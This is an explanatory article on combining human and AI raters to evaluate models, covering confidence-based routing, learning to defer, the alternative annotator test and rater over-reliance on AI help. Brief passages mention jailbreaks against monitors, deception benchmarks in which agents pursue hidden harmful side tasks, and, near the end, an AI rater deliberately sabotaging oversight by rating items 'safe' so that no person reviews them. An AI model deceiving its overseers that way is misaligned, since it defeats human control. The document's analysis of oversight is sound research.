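# Rating AI models with people and AI together

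## What it means for people and AI to rate a model together

Rating an AI model means judging its output against written criteria. The raters can be people, other AI models, or both. Developers use the judgements to compare models, train them and monitor them after release. People are slow and expensive raters, and they increasingly have to judge material beyond their knowledge. AI raters are quick and cheap but make their own mistakes, some of which a person would have caught. A mixed rating system is meant to use the better of the two judgements on each item.

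### One sentence and its label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why some lakes are green. The reply attributes the color to algal blooms fed by phosphorus and nitrogen, and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A rater has to judge whether that last sentence, called the item, is accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to illustrate the material in a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, which drew 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters also see the question and the full reply, because without them "these elements" could mean anything.

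A human rater is a person who judges items against written instructions. DeepMind hired its human raters through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a tutorial and a quiz, the raters researched each sentence online and marked it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They could also mark that a sentence contained no factual claim or that they could not assess it.

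The rubric, the written criteria by which raters judge an item, required every claim in a sentence to be accurate. The lake sentence makes two claims, one about phosphorus and one about nitrogen, so a mistake about either would make it inaccurate. The rubric also counted a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Taken literally, this includes any claim on which nobody has published anything. But raters could also answer "unsupported", which the researchers recorded as "inaccurate" when they reduced the answers to two categories. Two careful raters could therefore end up with opposite labels on an obscure claim.

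An AI rater is a model that judges items. Papers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge, an autorater or a grader. DeepMind's AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on step-by-step fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, gives its reasoning on each claim and outputs a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and kept the most common rating.

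Scoring any of these raters requires a reference label, the judgement that counts as correct, which for the lake sentence is "accurate". DeepMind got its reference labels from a separate pool of raters with training in fact-checking. Three of them judged each sentence, and the answer that at least two gave became the label. These labels are still opinions, so if the three shared a mistake, a rater who judged the sentence correctly would be marked wrong.

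This is tolerable for questions of fact, which is one reason the team started with them, but less so for questions such as whether a reply was considerate. In a talk on the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) said that the truth about facts is arguably more objective than judgements of preference or quality. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human values. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word and argued instead that people are the source of information about human values, however hard it is to get it from them. That version seems right, but it means that a reference label on such a question depends on whom the developer asked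 and how.

### How to score a rater

Accuracy is the share of items on which a rater matches the reference label. A rater who matches the label on 88 of 100 sentences is 88% accurate.

Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference label, but it is also easy to read too much into. Two raters who never read the sentences and each mark nine in ten "accurate" at random will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is zero for these two raters. Correcting for chance does not help when two raters trust the same mistaken web page and so give the same wrong labels.

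A majority vote takes several ratings of one item and keeps the most common. If raters erred independently, three raters who are each right 75% of the time would be right 84% of the time by majority, and five would be right 90% of the time. DeepMind's Prolific raters were individually right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five and a half ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, a much smaller gain than independence predicts. Some of the shortfall may come from the rule that a tie counted as "inaccurate", but most of it probably arises because some sentences are hard for everyone. More raters of the same kind therefore stop helping fairly soon, and adding a rater who fails on different sentences can help more than adding one who is slightly better. This is much of the reason for combining people with AI.

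Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. DeepMind calculated the AI rater's confidence from repeated runs, so if 34 of 40 usable runs rated a sentence "accurate", the confidence was 85%. The rater is well calibrated if about 85% of its ratings are correct on sentences where its confidence is about 85%. A rater can be well calibrated without being skilled. One who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence is useless for telling the good ratings from the bad.

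### What developers use ratings for

The first use is evaluation. A developer rates a sample of a model's outputs and reports the average, such as the share of accurate sentences. Rater errors can bias this average. If 90% of a model's sentences are accurate, and a rater correctly judges 88% of accurate sentences and 88% of inaccurate ones, the rater will mark about 80% of the sentences as accurate (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12). A better model, with 95% accurate sentences, would score about 84%. Both models look worse than they are, and the five-point gap between them shrinks to less than four.

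The second use is training, where developers often rely on a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which outputs people will rate highly. Typically a person compares two outputs and marks the better one, and after many comparisons the reward model can score any new output. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. Jain and colleagues also used a reward model in a smaller role, to select which of the AI rater's many fact-checks to show to people. Rater errors do more damage in training than in evaluation because the model can learn to repeat them, while in an evaluation they may only change its score by a few points. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward replies that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones.

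Third, developers monitor models after release. Raters now judge live exchanges, often to decide whether a user is trying to get dangerous help. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the available raters from cheapest to most expensive: small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, language models that output a probability of harm, general models with a suitable prompt, and people. People are by far the slowest, and showing them more of a conversation raises privacy concerns, but they may be harder to fool, since some "jailbreak" prompts work universally on language models. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these raters because their failures are partly uncorrelated, which is also the reasoning behind majority votes, but they note that current research has not quantified the benefit.

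All of this concerns single items. An item can be a sentence, a whole conversation, or a run, which is the full sequence of steps an AI agent takes on one task. A system-level assessment is a judgement about how a deployed system behaves across many items, users or weeks. For example, rating a single reply from a tutoring assistant can't show whether the assistant leaves its students able to work without it.

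### Three ways to combine people and AI

One way is routing, in which the person and the AI rate separately and a rule determines whose rating counts for each item. Jain and colleagues, who call this hybridization, used the AI's rating where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people for the rest. The AI's rating would presumably have counted for the lake sentence, which any search would confirm. Routing also saves human time, because people rate only some of the items. A variant averages the two ratings on every item.

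Alternatively, in rater assistance, the AI helps a person who still makes the judgement. The person might see the AI's search results, its reasoning or its verdict. They may over-rely on the AI, following it where it is wrong and so doing worse than they would without it, or under-rely on it, failing to use it where it is right. A single accuracy figure can hide both problems, so Bridgers recommends splitting the items by whether the AI was correct and comparing people with and without help on each part. In the DeepMind project, the assistant was better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts, so the researchers could test whether its help brought ordinary raters closer to a standard that neither they nor the AI reached alone.

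In the third way, the AI rates everything and people check a sample. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) applied this to research papers in *AutoAnalysis*. Their AI agents screened 15,495 records to find experiments on people working with generative AI, kept 420 papers and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. That modest description is right, because even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. They also had an agent built on a different family of models audit a larger sample. It agreed closely with the first agents, but they point out that this does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors.

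Researchers call it complementarity when any of these arrangements produces more accurate ratings than either the people or the AI alone. This standard is demanding, and researchers did not always apply it in the work that led up to mixed rating.

### From scalable to amplified oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of getting good behaviour from an AI when the true test of that behaviour is impractical to apply often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask every time. This version of the problem assumes that people's answers are reliable and that the only difficulty is getting enough of them.

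Later writers focused on a different problem, that the judge may be wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the 2016 definition with Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition, which describes scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Google DeepMind's safety team switched to the term "amplified oversight" in 2024 because "scalable" wrongly suggested covering large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. The team's aim was to judge any single situation as well as a person who fully understood the AI's reasons. The team still uses the new term. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe the goal as letting weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. A working rating system usually has both problems, too many items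 and some that are too hard to judge. Routing mostly addresses the first problem, and assistance mostly addresses the second.

In early work on the harder problem, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed those data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. People may have answered for themselves where they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise, which would let them do better than either alone without really scrutinizing the model's claims. The advantage would then shrink as models come to know what the people know. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight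 protocols in production.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Many studies compare the teams only with people alone, which makes AI assistance look like a success even where the AI would have done better unaided.

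The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows the pattern with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
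| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, and that people who are bad at it do not. Their experiments varied so much that the pooled averages are a poor guide to any one application. Recchia and colleagues note that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Although the 2026 update covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies, it found similar effects: 0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the update's 1,955 results.

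In more than 95% of the systems the review covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which in rating is called rater assistance. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their small average gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The review is therefore strong evidence against showing every rater the AI's answer in the hope that it helps, but it provides very little evidence about routing. A developer whose AI rater beats ordinary raters overall is in the same situation as in the fake hotel review example. The solution is to find the items on which people still do better, if there are any, and send people only those.

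## Deciding which items go to an AI rater and which to a person

A developer who wants people to rate only the items they would rate more accurately than the AI has to pick those items before anyone knows the right answers. The usual way is to measure the AI rater's confidence on each item and give people the items where it is low.

### Routing by confidence

The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the AI rater many times on each item, as DeepMind did, and take the most common rating as the AI's rating and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence.
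2. Collect some items that already have reference labels and human ratings. For each possible threshold, work out how accurate the ratings would be if the AI's rating counted above it and the people's rating counted at or below it. Keep the threshold that does best.
3. Apply this threshold to new items, so that people rate only those at or below it.

The items in step 2 should be held-out data, meaning items the developer doesn't use later to report results. Otherwise the threshold partly fits chance features of those items, and the reported accuracy is too high.

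If a share s of the items goes to people, routing changes overall accuracy by

s × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on those items).

People can be much worse than the AI overall and still improve the ratings, as long as they are better on the items they get. Their accuracy on the other items doesn't matter, because the AI rates those.

Jain and colleagues name two conditions for this. The AI's confidence must be well calibrated, so that its accuracy falls where its confidence falls. People's errors must also not coincide with the AI's, because if people fail wherever the AI is unsure, the difference in the formula disappears. More precisely, routing needs correct ratings to get higher confidence than wrong ones, a property statisticians call discrimination. A rater can be calibrated without it, for example by reporting the same confidence on every item. A rater that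 overstates its confidence by ten points everywhere is badly calibrated but still usable, because the best threshold is just ten points higher.

### A gain of 1.6 points in fact-checking

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, 475 people rated the 1,918 sentences without any AI help. The AI rater matched the expert labels on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority vote matched them on 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote. With a threshold of 0.62, the combined ratings matched 89.3% of the expert labels.

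A confidence of 0.62 is close to the minimum of 0.5, since the more common of two ratings always has at least half the runs. The AI rater had about 33 usable runs per sentence on average, so people rated the sentences on which the runs split roughly 20 to 13 or more evenly. These 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and people on 71.3%, so giving them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. The same figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. The AI's accuracy was therefore about 32 points lower on the sentences that divided its runs than on the rest, compared with about 11 points lower for people.

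Having people rate one sentence in seven removes about one in eight of the AI's errors. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 1,918 sentences they report the result on, which they list as a key limitation. The 89.3% is therefore probably slightly too high, and the significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't account for their search over thresholds. Still, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. When the researchers later collected new ratings from people with more practice, the old threshold gave 90.3%. That is some reassurance, but the sentences and the AI's ratings were the same, so nobody has tested the threshold on new sentences.

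### Routing on nine sources

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result extends beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The results were disappointing, and the researchers had no reason to want that, since Rishub Jain, who directed the project, was also a first author of the DeepMind study.

The team collected 1,886 items from nine existing sources. The items included factual questions that people can look up, reading comprehension on long stories, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Three sources contained conversations or runs in which an AI might be deceiving someone, and raters had to say whether its behavior was suspicious. In one of these, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be secretly trying to get the user to click on a suspicious link. In another, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does routine office work and may be pursuing a harmful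 side task.

The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer, because this predicted correctness slightly better than the share of runs that gave that answer. At least three people from a pool of 420 on Prolific also answered each item. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so calling them "unassisted" is slightly inaccurate. Any AI use probably made their errors more like the AI rater's.

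GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of the items from one factual source correctly, so the researchers left that source out of the routing experiments. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested on the other 952. The AI alone scored 68.9%, the majority vote of the human raters 49.9%, and the best routing 69.3%.

The difference between 68.9% and 69.3% is four items. Three of them came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people can look up and the source most like the DeepMind task. Accuracy there rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, which happens to be the same 1.6 points. Three items are very weak evidence, but they fit the pattern we would expect if routing works mainly where people can find the answer themselves. The researchers estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance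 that a test at the usual level would report an effect if there were none.

### The best that any router could do

A router chooses between two existing answers, so a perfect one is right whenever at least one of the two is right. Either the AI is right, or the AI is wrong and the people are right, and these cases don't overlap. The ceiling is therefore

Pr(AI right) + Pr(AI wrong, people right).

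Xu and colleagues found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. If 8.9% is a share of the test items, then even perfect routing between the AI and people would raise accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to at most 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger follow-up, again with Jain as lead author. It has 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 human raters. They call the 8.9% quantity the opportunity and its opposite, the share of items on which the AI is right and people are wrong, the risk. A perfect router beats the better of the two sources by whichever of these is smaller. The full split of the items follows from the published figures:

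| Share of items | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Perfect router | 77.8% | 78.0% |

An unrealized gain of nine to thirteen points is large, but both teams chose their tasks partly because the tasks left room for improvement. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%. The possible gain on a developer's ordinary rating work may be much smaller.

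The table also shows how selective a router has to be. Sending a group of items to people helps only if the group contains more items that only people get right than items that only the AI gets right. In the study with GPT-5-mini, the second kind was three times as common as the first, so a useful signal would have had to select items of the first kind at more than three times the rate of the second.

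### Why confidence did not find those items

The AI's 19-point lead is one reason for the small gain in the study by Xu and colleagues, and the first they list. It can't be the only reason, because people in the follow-up scored 62.5%, nearly as much as Sonnet, and routing still did not help on average. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, half of them with people who had AI help. Even the best routing rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. They picked the best rule after seeing the test results, which makes routing look better than it would in practice. But they also compared routing with whichever source turned out better, which a developer would not know for sure in advance.

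So the signal itself must be weak, and it seems to have failed in two different ways.

On the deception items, the AI's confidence did not help identify its wrong answers. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a coin toss. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or recalibrating confidence, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the three deception sources. Recalibration can't fix this because it makes the confidence values more realistic but leaves the items in essentially the same order. The main cause was SHADE-Arena, where GPT-5-mini got about 40% of the transcripts wrong while remaining confident.

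Some of those errors may be artifacts of the labels. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful side task, and as innocent if it finished the main task but not the side task. An agent that finished the main task but tried and failed at the side task would therefore count as innocent, and a rater who spotted the attempt would be marked wrong. It is unclear how often this happened, but it would lower both accuracy and AUROC.

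On the other sources, low confidence did coincide with many of the AI's errors, but people got most of the same items wrong. The researchers picked out the items with the lowest AI confidence in each source, 122 in the test set. GPT-5-mini was right on only 46 of these (37.7%), far below its usual accuracy, and the people's majority vote was right on 43. Only the AI was right on 22, only the people were right on 19, and both were wrong on 57, so a perfect router would have got 65 right. Giving all 122 items to people would have produced three fewer correct answers than leaving them with the AI.

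The main difference from the DeepMind result is how well people did on the AI's low-confidence items. The AI did much worse than usual on these items in both studies, but DeepMind's fact-checkers were right on 71% of them, while the people in the nine-source study were right on 35%. A patient person can usually check a chatbot's sentence online, but that is less true of a hard logic puzzle or a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The majority vote got none of the 11 low-confidence items from that set right, though the researchers acknowledge that experts might have done better.

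An item's content may be a better basis for routing than confidence. Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and the AI disagreed, and the errors seemed to depend on content. In FACTS Search, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at questions that chain several facts together. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, and the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. A router that recognized the type of item could use these patterns, but the researchers found them after the fact and from few errors, since GPT-5-mini got only 15 Hidden Agenda transcripts wrong in total. Shi and colleagues tested many routing methods, including one built on these patterns, and concluded that the methods added little on average.

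### Routing rules and learning to defer

Any confidence-based router also needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision. Xu and colleagues compared four:

| Rule | The people's answer counts when | Accuracy on 952 items |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | the AI's confidence is below T | 69.2% |
| Two thresholds | the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the people's is above another | 69.3% |
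| One threshold plus comparison | the AI's confidence is below T and no higher than the people's | 69.3% |
| Comparison only | the people's confidence is at least as high as the AI's | tested on the low-confidence items only |

The difference between 69.2% and 69.3% is one item, so these results can't rank the rules. The comparison-only rule saves no human work, because people must rate every item before the router can decide anything. The other three need people only where the AI's confidence is low. The two-threshold rule is the easiest to overfit. The researchers searched 10,201 pairs of thresholds for each group of data, and some groups had fewer than 60 items to search on.

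All four rules are approximations to a problem that machine learning researchers have studied since the late 2010s under the name of learning to defer. Let a(x) be the AI's rating of item x, h(x) the person's rating and y the reference label. The router r(x) is 1 if the item goes to a person and 0 if the AI's rating counts. A person's rating costs c, measured in errors. The aim is to choose r to minimize

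E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{a(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{h(x) ≠ y} + c) ],

where E is the average over items and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the developer pays for the AI's errors on the items the AI keeps, and for the person's errors plus the person's time on the rest. Each item adds to this sum separately, so the best router can consider them one at a time. It sends x to a person exactly when

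Pr(person right | x) − Pr(AI right | x) > c.

If c is 0.02, a human rating is worth buying when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two points.

The one-threshold rule assumes that people are equally accurate on every item, which is false. People in the DeepMind study were right about 80% of the time, so a developer relying on that assumption would have set the threshold near 0.8. But there was a gain only at thresholds below 0.74, because people are also less accurate on the items that are hard for the AI. Choosing the threshold using labeled data corrects for this on average, but not for each item.

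The comparison rule estimates both sides of the inequality and so comes closest to the theory, but only if people's stated confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. Shi and colleagues fitted one model to predict whether the AI would be right and another to predict whether the people would be, each using both confidence scores. This implements the inequality almost directly, but it was among the rules whose results averaged −0.3 points. Following the theory can't make up for signals that carry too little information about who is right.

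In its full form, learning to defer also trains the AI rater, so that it can specialize in the items people are bad at. A developer who uses someone else's finished model can't train it this way, and both Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues divided items between people and an AI rater that was already fixed. Jain and colleagues also object that the standard theory treats people's accuracy as fixed, when it changes with practice and with the help they get.

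### Testing whether an AI rater can replace annotators

Setting a threshold requires reference labels, and many developers have only a few human raters who disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an AI rater may replace the people in this situation. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have rated.

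The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have rated the same sentences, and leave out Carla. For each sentence, count how many of the remaining annotators the AI agrees with, and how many Carla agrees with. If Ana and Ben both chose "accurate", the AI chose "accurate" and Carla chose "inaccurate", the AI does better on that sentence. Ties count for both. Over all the sentences, this gives the share on which the AI was at least as good as Carla, written ρᶠ, and the share on which Carla was at least as good as the AI, written ρʰ. The AI "wins" against Carla if a one-sided t-test rejects the hypothesis

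ρᶠ ≤ ρʰ − ε.

The next steps are to repeat this with Ana and Ben left out, correct for having run several tests, and count the AI's wins. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε accounts for the money and effort that the AI saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε = 0.2, an AI that is at least as good as an expert on 75% of items can count as beating an expert who is at least as good as the AI on 90%, given enough items. An AI that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given what it saves, but it may still be worse than the people it replaces.

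They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The results depended on the criterion as much as on the model. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when rating colors but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine criteria. Newer models would probably pass more often, but these uneven results are a good reason to run the test separately for each criterion.

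The test measures agreement with the other annotators, which is a serious limitation for mixed rating. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels, an AI that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets the best possible score. An AI rater that is better than the annotators therefore loses points where most of them are wrong. The majority vote of DeepMind's ordinary raters differed from the experts on about a fifth of the sentences, so a perfect fact-checker would score worse than the majority vote on many of those. Calderon and colleagues suggest variants that compare the AI with a single expert or test whether it outperforms people, and a developer with a strong AI rater should probably start with those.

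The test also gives one result for a whole set of items, whereas routing requires a decision on each. DeepMind's AI rater was better than ordinary raters overall but worse on 280 sentences, which a single result would not show. One sensible way to combine the two would be to run the test only on items above the routing threshold, since nobody will check the AI's ratings of those.

### Whether people will have anything left to rate

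One objection to routing is that AI raters keep improving. Sending items to people can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, so it can add at most 1.7 points to a rater that is right 98.3% of the time, as GPT-5-mini was on the source that Xu and colleagues dropped. On this view, routing is a temporary measure, and the 0.4-point gain shows how little it will add as AI raters improve.

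Jain and colleagues reply that people may keep complementary skills even when the AI is better overall, because the AI can fail unexpectedly on particular items and may be easier to fool. The evidence supports the claim that people have complementary skills. People were right on 8.9% and 12.7% of items where the AI was wrong, and a second AI complements the first less well than people do. On held-out items, Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. A perfect router between the two models would reach 74.9%, and one between people and either model would reach at least 78.1%.

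But Jain and colleagues also suggest that the AI's confidence can locate its unexpected failures, and later studies weaken this part of their argument most. The AI's confidence was uninformative on the deception items, which are the kind of judgement developers most want people to contribute to. People clearly know things that the AI raters don't, but outside fact-checking, nobody has yet shown a dependable way to tell when this is the case.

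The claim about being harder to fool is mostly untested. In both studies, raters judged fixed items, and no model was learning to exploit the rater's weaknesses, as a model can during training.

Another reply is that people are the authority on their own values. Jain and colleagues add that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Neither their study nor the nine-source one can test this, since both scored raters against fixed answers. The follow-up comes a little closer, and its result is awkward for this argument. On 120 items about bias and fairness, cases where the model was right and people were wrong made up a large share. A defender can fairly object that the answer key replaces people's judgement with that of whoever wrote it, but three strangers from Prolific are not obviously the right source either. The argument from values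 also supports giving people a different job from rating individual items. Jain and colleagues mention that if AI raters take over, people will still have to write the rules they follow and check their work.

The last reply is that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the rating process, so developers should not rely entirely on AI raters until they have better ways to supervise them. People can sabotage ratings too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that. Neither study included an AI rater that was trying to deceive anyone, so this reply is based on reasoning, not on their results. It seems the strongest of the three, because it holds even if AI raters become more accurate than people at everything.

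However, it is an argument against routing by confidence in particular, because the AI rater's own confidence determines which items a person sees. An AI could deliberately let something through by rating it "safe" every time, and no one would look. Honest errors can have the same effect, as the confident mistakes on SHADE-Arena show. If trust is the reason for keeping people, some of the items they see have to be chosen by a rule that the AI can't influence. The simplest such rule is to take a random sample of the items on which the AI is sure.

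## Choosing what AI help to show a human rater

When an item goes to a person, the developer has to decide what that person sees. The AI has usually rated the item already, so showing its search results, reasoning and verdict takes no extra work. But the items routed to people are those on which the AI is unsure and often wrong. In the DeepMind experiment, people without help beat the AI by about 11 points on those items, and help that steers them towards the AI's answer could eliminate that advantage.

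### What an assistant can show

Jain and colleagues show a typical output from their assistant, for a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims and quotes three web pages. It compares a daily need of 40 mg with a US Department of Agriculture figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries, and concludes with 95% confidence that the sentence is accurate.

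One of the three quotes, from an article on berries, gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The AI's reasoning leaves out this range, although at the lower end 100 g of strawberries would cover only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict is probably still right, but only a rater who reads the quotes would learn that the sources differ. So the choice of what to show a rater matters even when it all comes from the same AI.

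| What the rater sees | How it may help | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Saves the rater from thinking up queries | Many results are irrelevant, and they take time to read |
| Quoted evidence | Points to the passages that matter | The AI may have picked quotes that favor one answer |
| Reasoning | Breaks the item into claims that the rater can check one by one | A fluent argument can hide a gap |
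| Verdict | Gives a quick answer that is often right | The rater can copy it without checking |
| Confidence | Tells the rater when to be suspicious | It is no use if the AI is badly calibrated, and people may ignore it |
| Two opposed arguments | Sets out the case for each answer | It doubles the reading, and the wrong side may argue better |

A written critique lists the faults in an output, combining reasoning with an implied verdict. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to point out bugs in AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that critics that point out more real faults invent more false ones. A rater then has to work out which faults are real, which may be as hard as finding them.

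### Ten groups of raters, one useful display

Most studies of AI help compare one or two displays. Jain and colleagues compared nine, along with an unassisted control group. They split their raters into ten groups of about 72 people, and each group saw only one version. One group saw only search results, and another also saw the quotes the AI had picked out. Six groups saw some combination of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Every display carried a warning that the AI could be misleading.

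The researchers scored the groups on the 280 sentences that their routing rule sends to people, which are those where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The figures below are the average accuracy of individual raters, not of majority votes. For the two groups without split figures, the table gives the significance test result.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
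|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

One chart's caption gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only the appendix's figure fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is calculated from the 69.8%, the 86% and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences, and is not a published figure.

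Search results with quoted evidence were the only display with a statistically significant advantage over no help (p = 0.023). But the researchers made nine such comparisons, and if none of the displays worked, the chance that at least one would look this good would be roughly one in five. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, the gain from evidence was smaller and not significant (72.4% against 68.9%). The advantage of quoted evidence is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

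This result makes sense because the AI was good at finding relevant pages even where it judged them badly, and the evidence display shows what it found without its judgments. The display still isn't neutral, because the quotes came from one of the AI's runs that had reached its majority verdict. Perhaps quotes from runs that reached opposite verdicts would help more, but nobody in this experiment saw those without the arguments attached.

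### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The table's last two columns explain why the fuller displays disappointed. Verdicts with reasoning raised accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points where the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, the net effect was

0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 ≈ +2.4 points,

which was too small to distinguish from zero. Quoted evidence helped less where the AI was right but did no damage where it was wrong, so its net gain was about six points.

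Jain and colleagues compared assisted with unassisted raters on the items that the AI got wrong. They found significant over-reliance in three groups: raters shown reasoning and a verdict, raters shown reasoning, a verdict and the AI's confidence, and raters shown a verdict and confidence without reasoning. Showing a verdict alone also lowered accuracy on these items, but not significantly. Every group also under-relied on the AI, since even the group at 86% was sometimes wrong where the AI was right.

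A loss on the items that the AI gets wrong doesn't prove that raters behaved foolishly. Someone who takes advice from a source that is right 60% of the time will sometimes follow it into an error, even if they weigh it perfectly. The developer needs to know whether the gains on items the AI gets right outweigh the losses on items it gets wrong, so both results are necessary. Splitting the items by the AI's final verdict is also crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because a wrong verdict can rest on accurate quotes, and some raters who seem to resist bad advice may be making good use of those quotes.

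Warnings and confidence scores did not prevent the damage. The interface showed confidence as a word and a percentage, and it labeled even 65% as "low". Raters who saw the confidence score on these 280 sentences therefore presumably saw "low" next to every verdict, but they still followed wrong verdicts too often.

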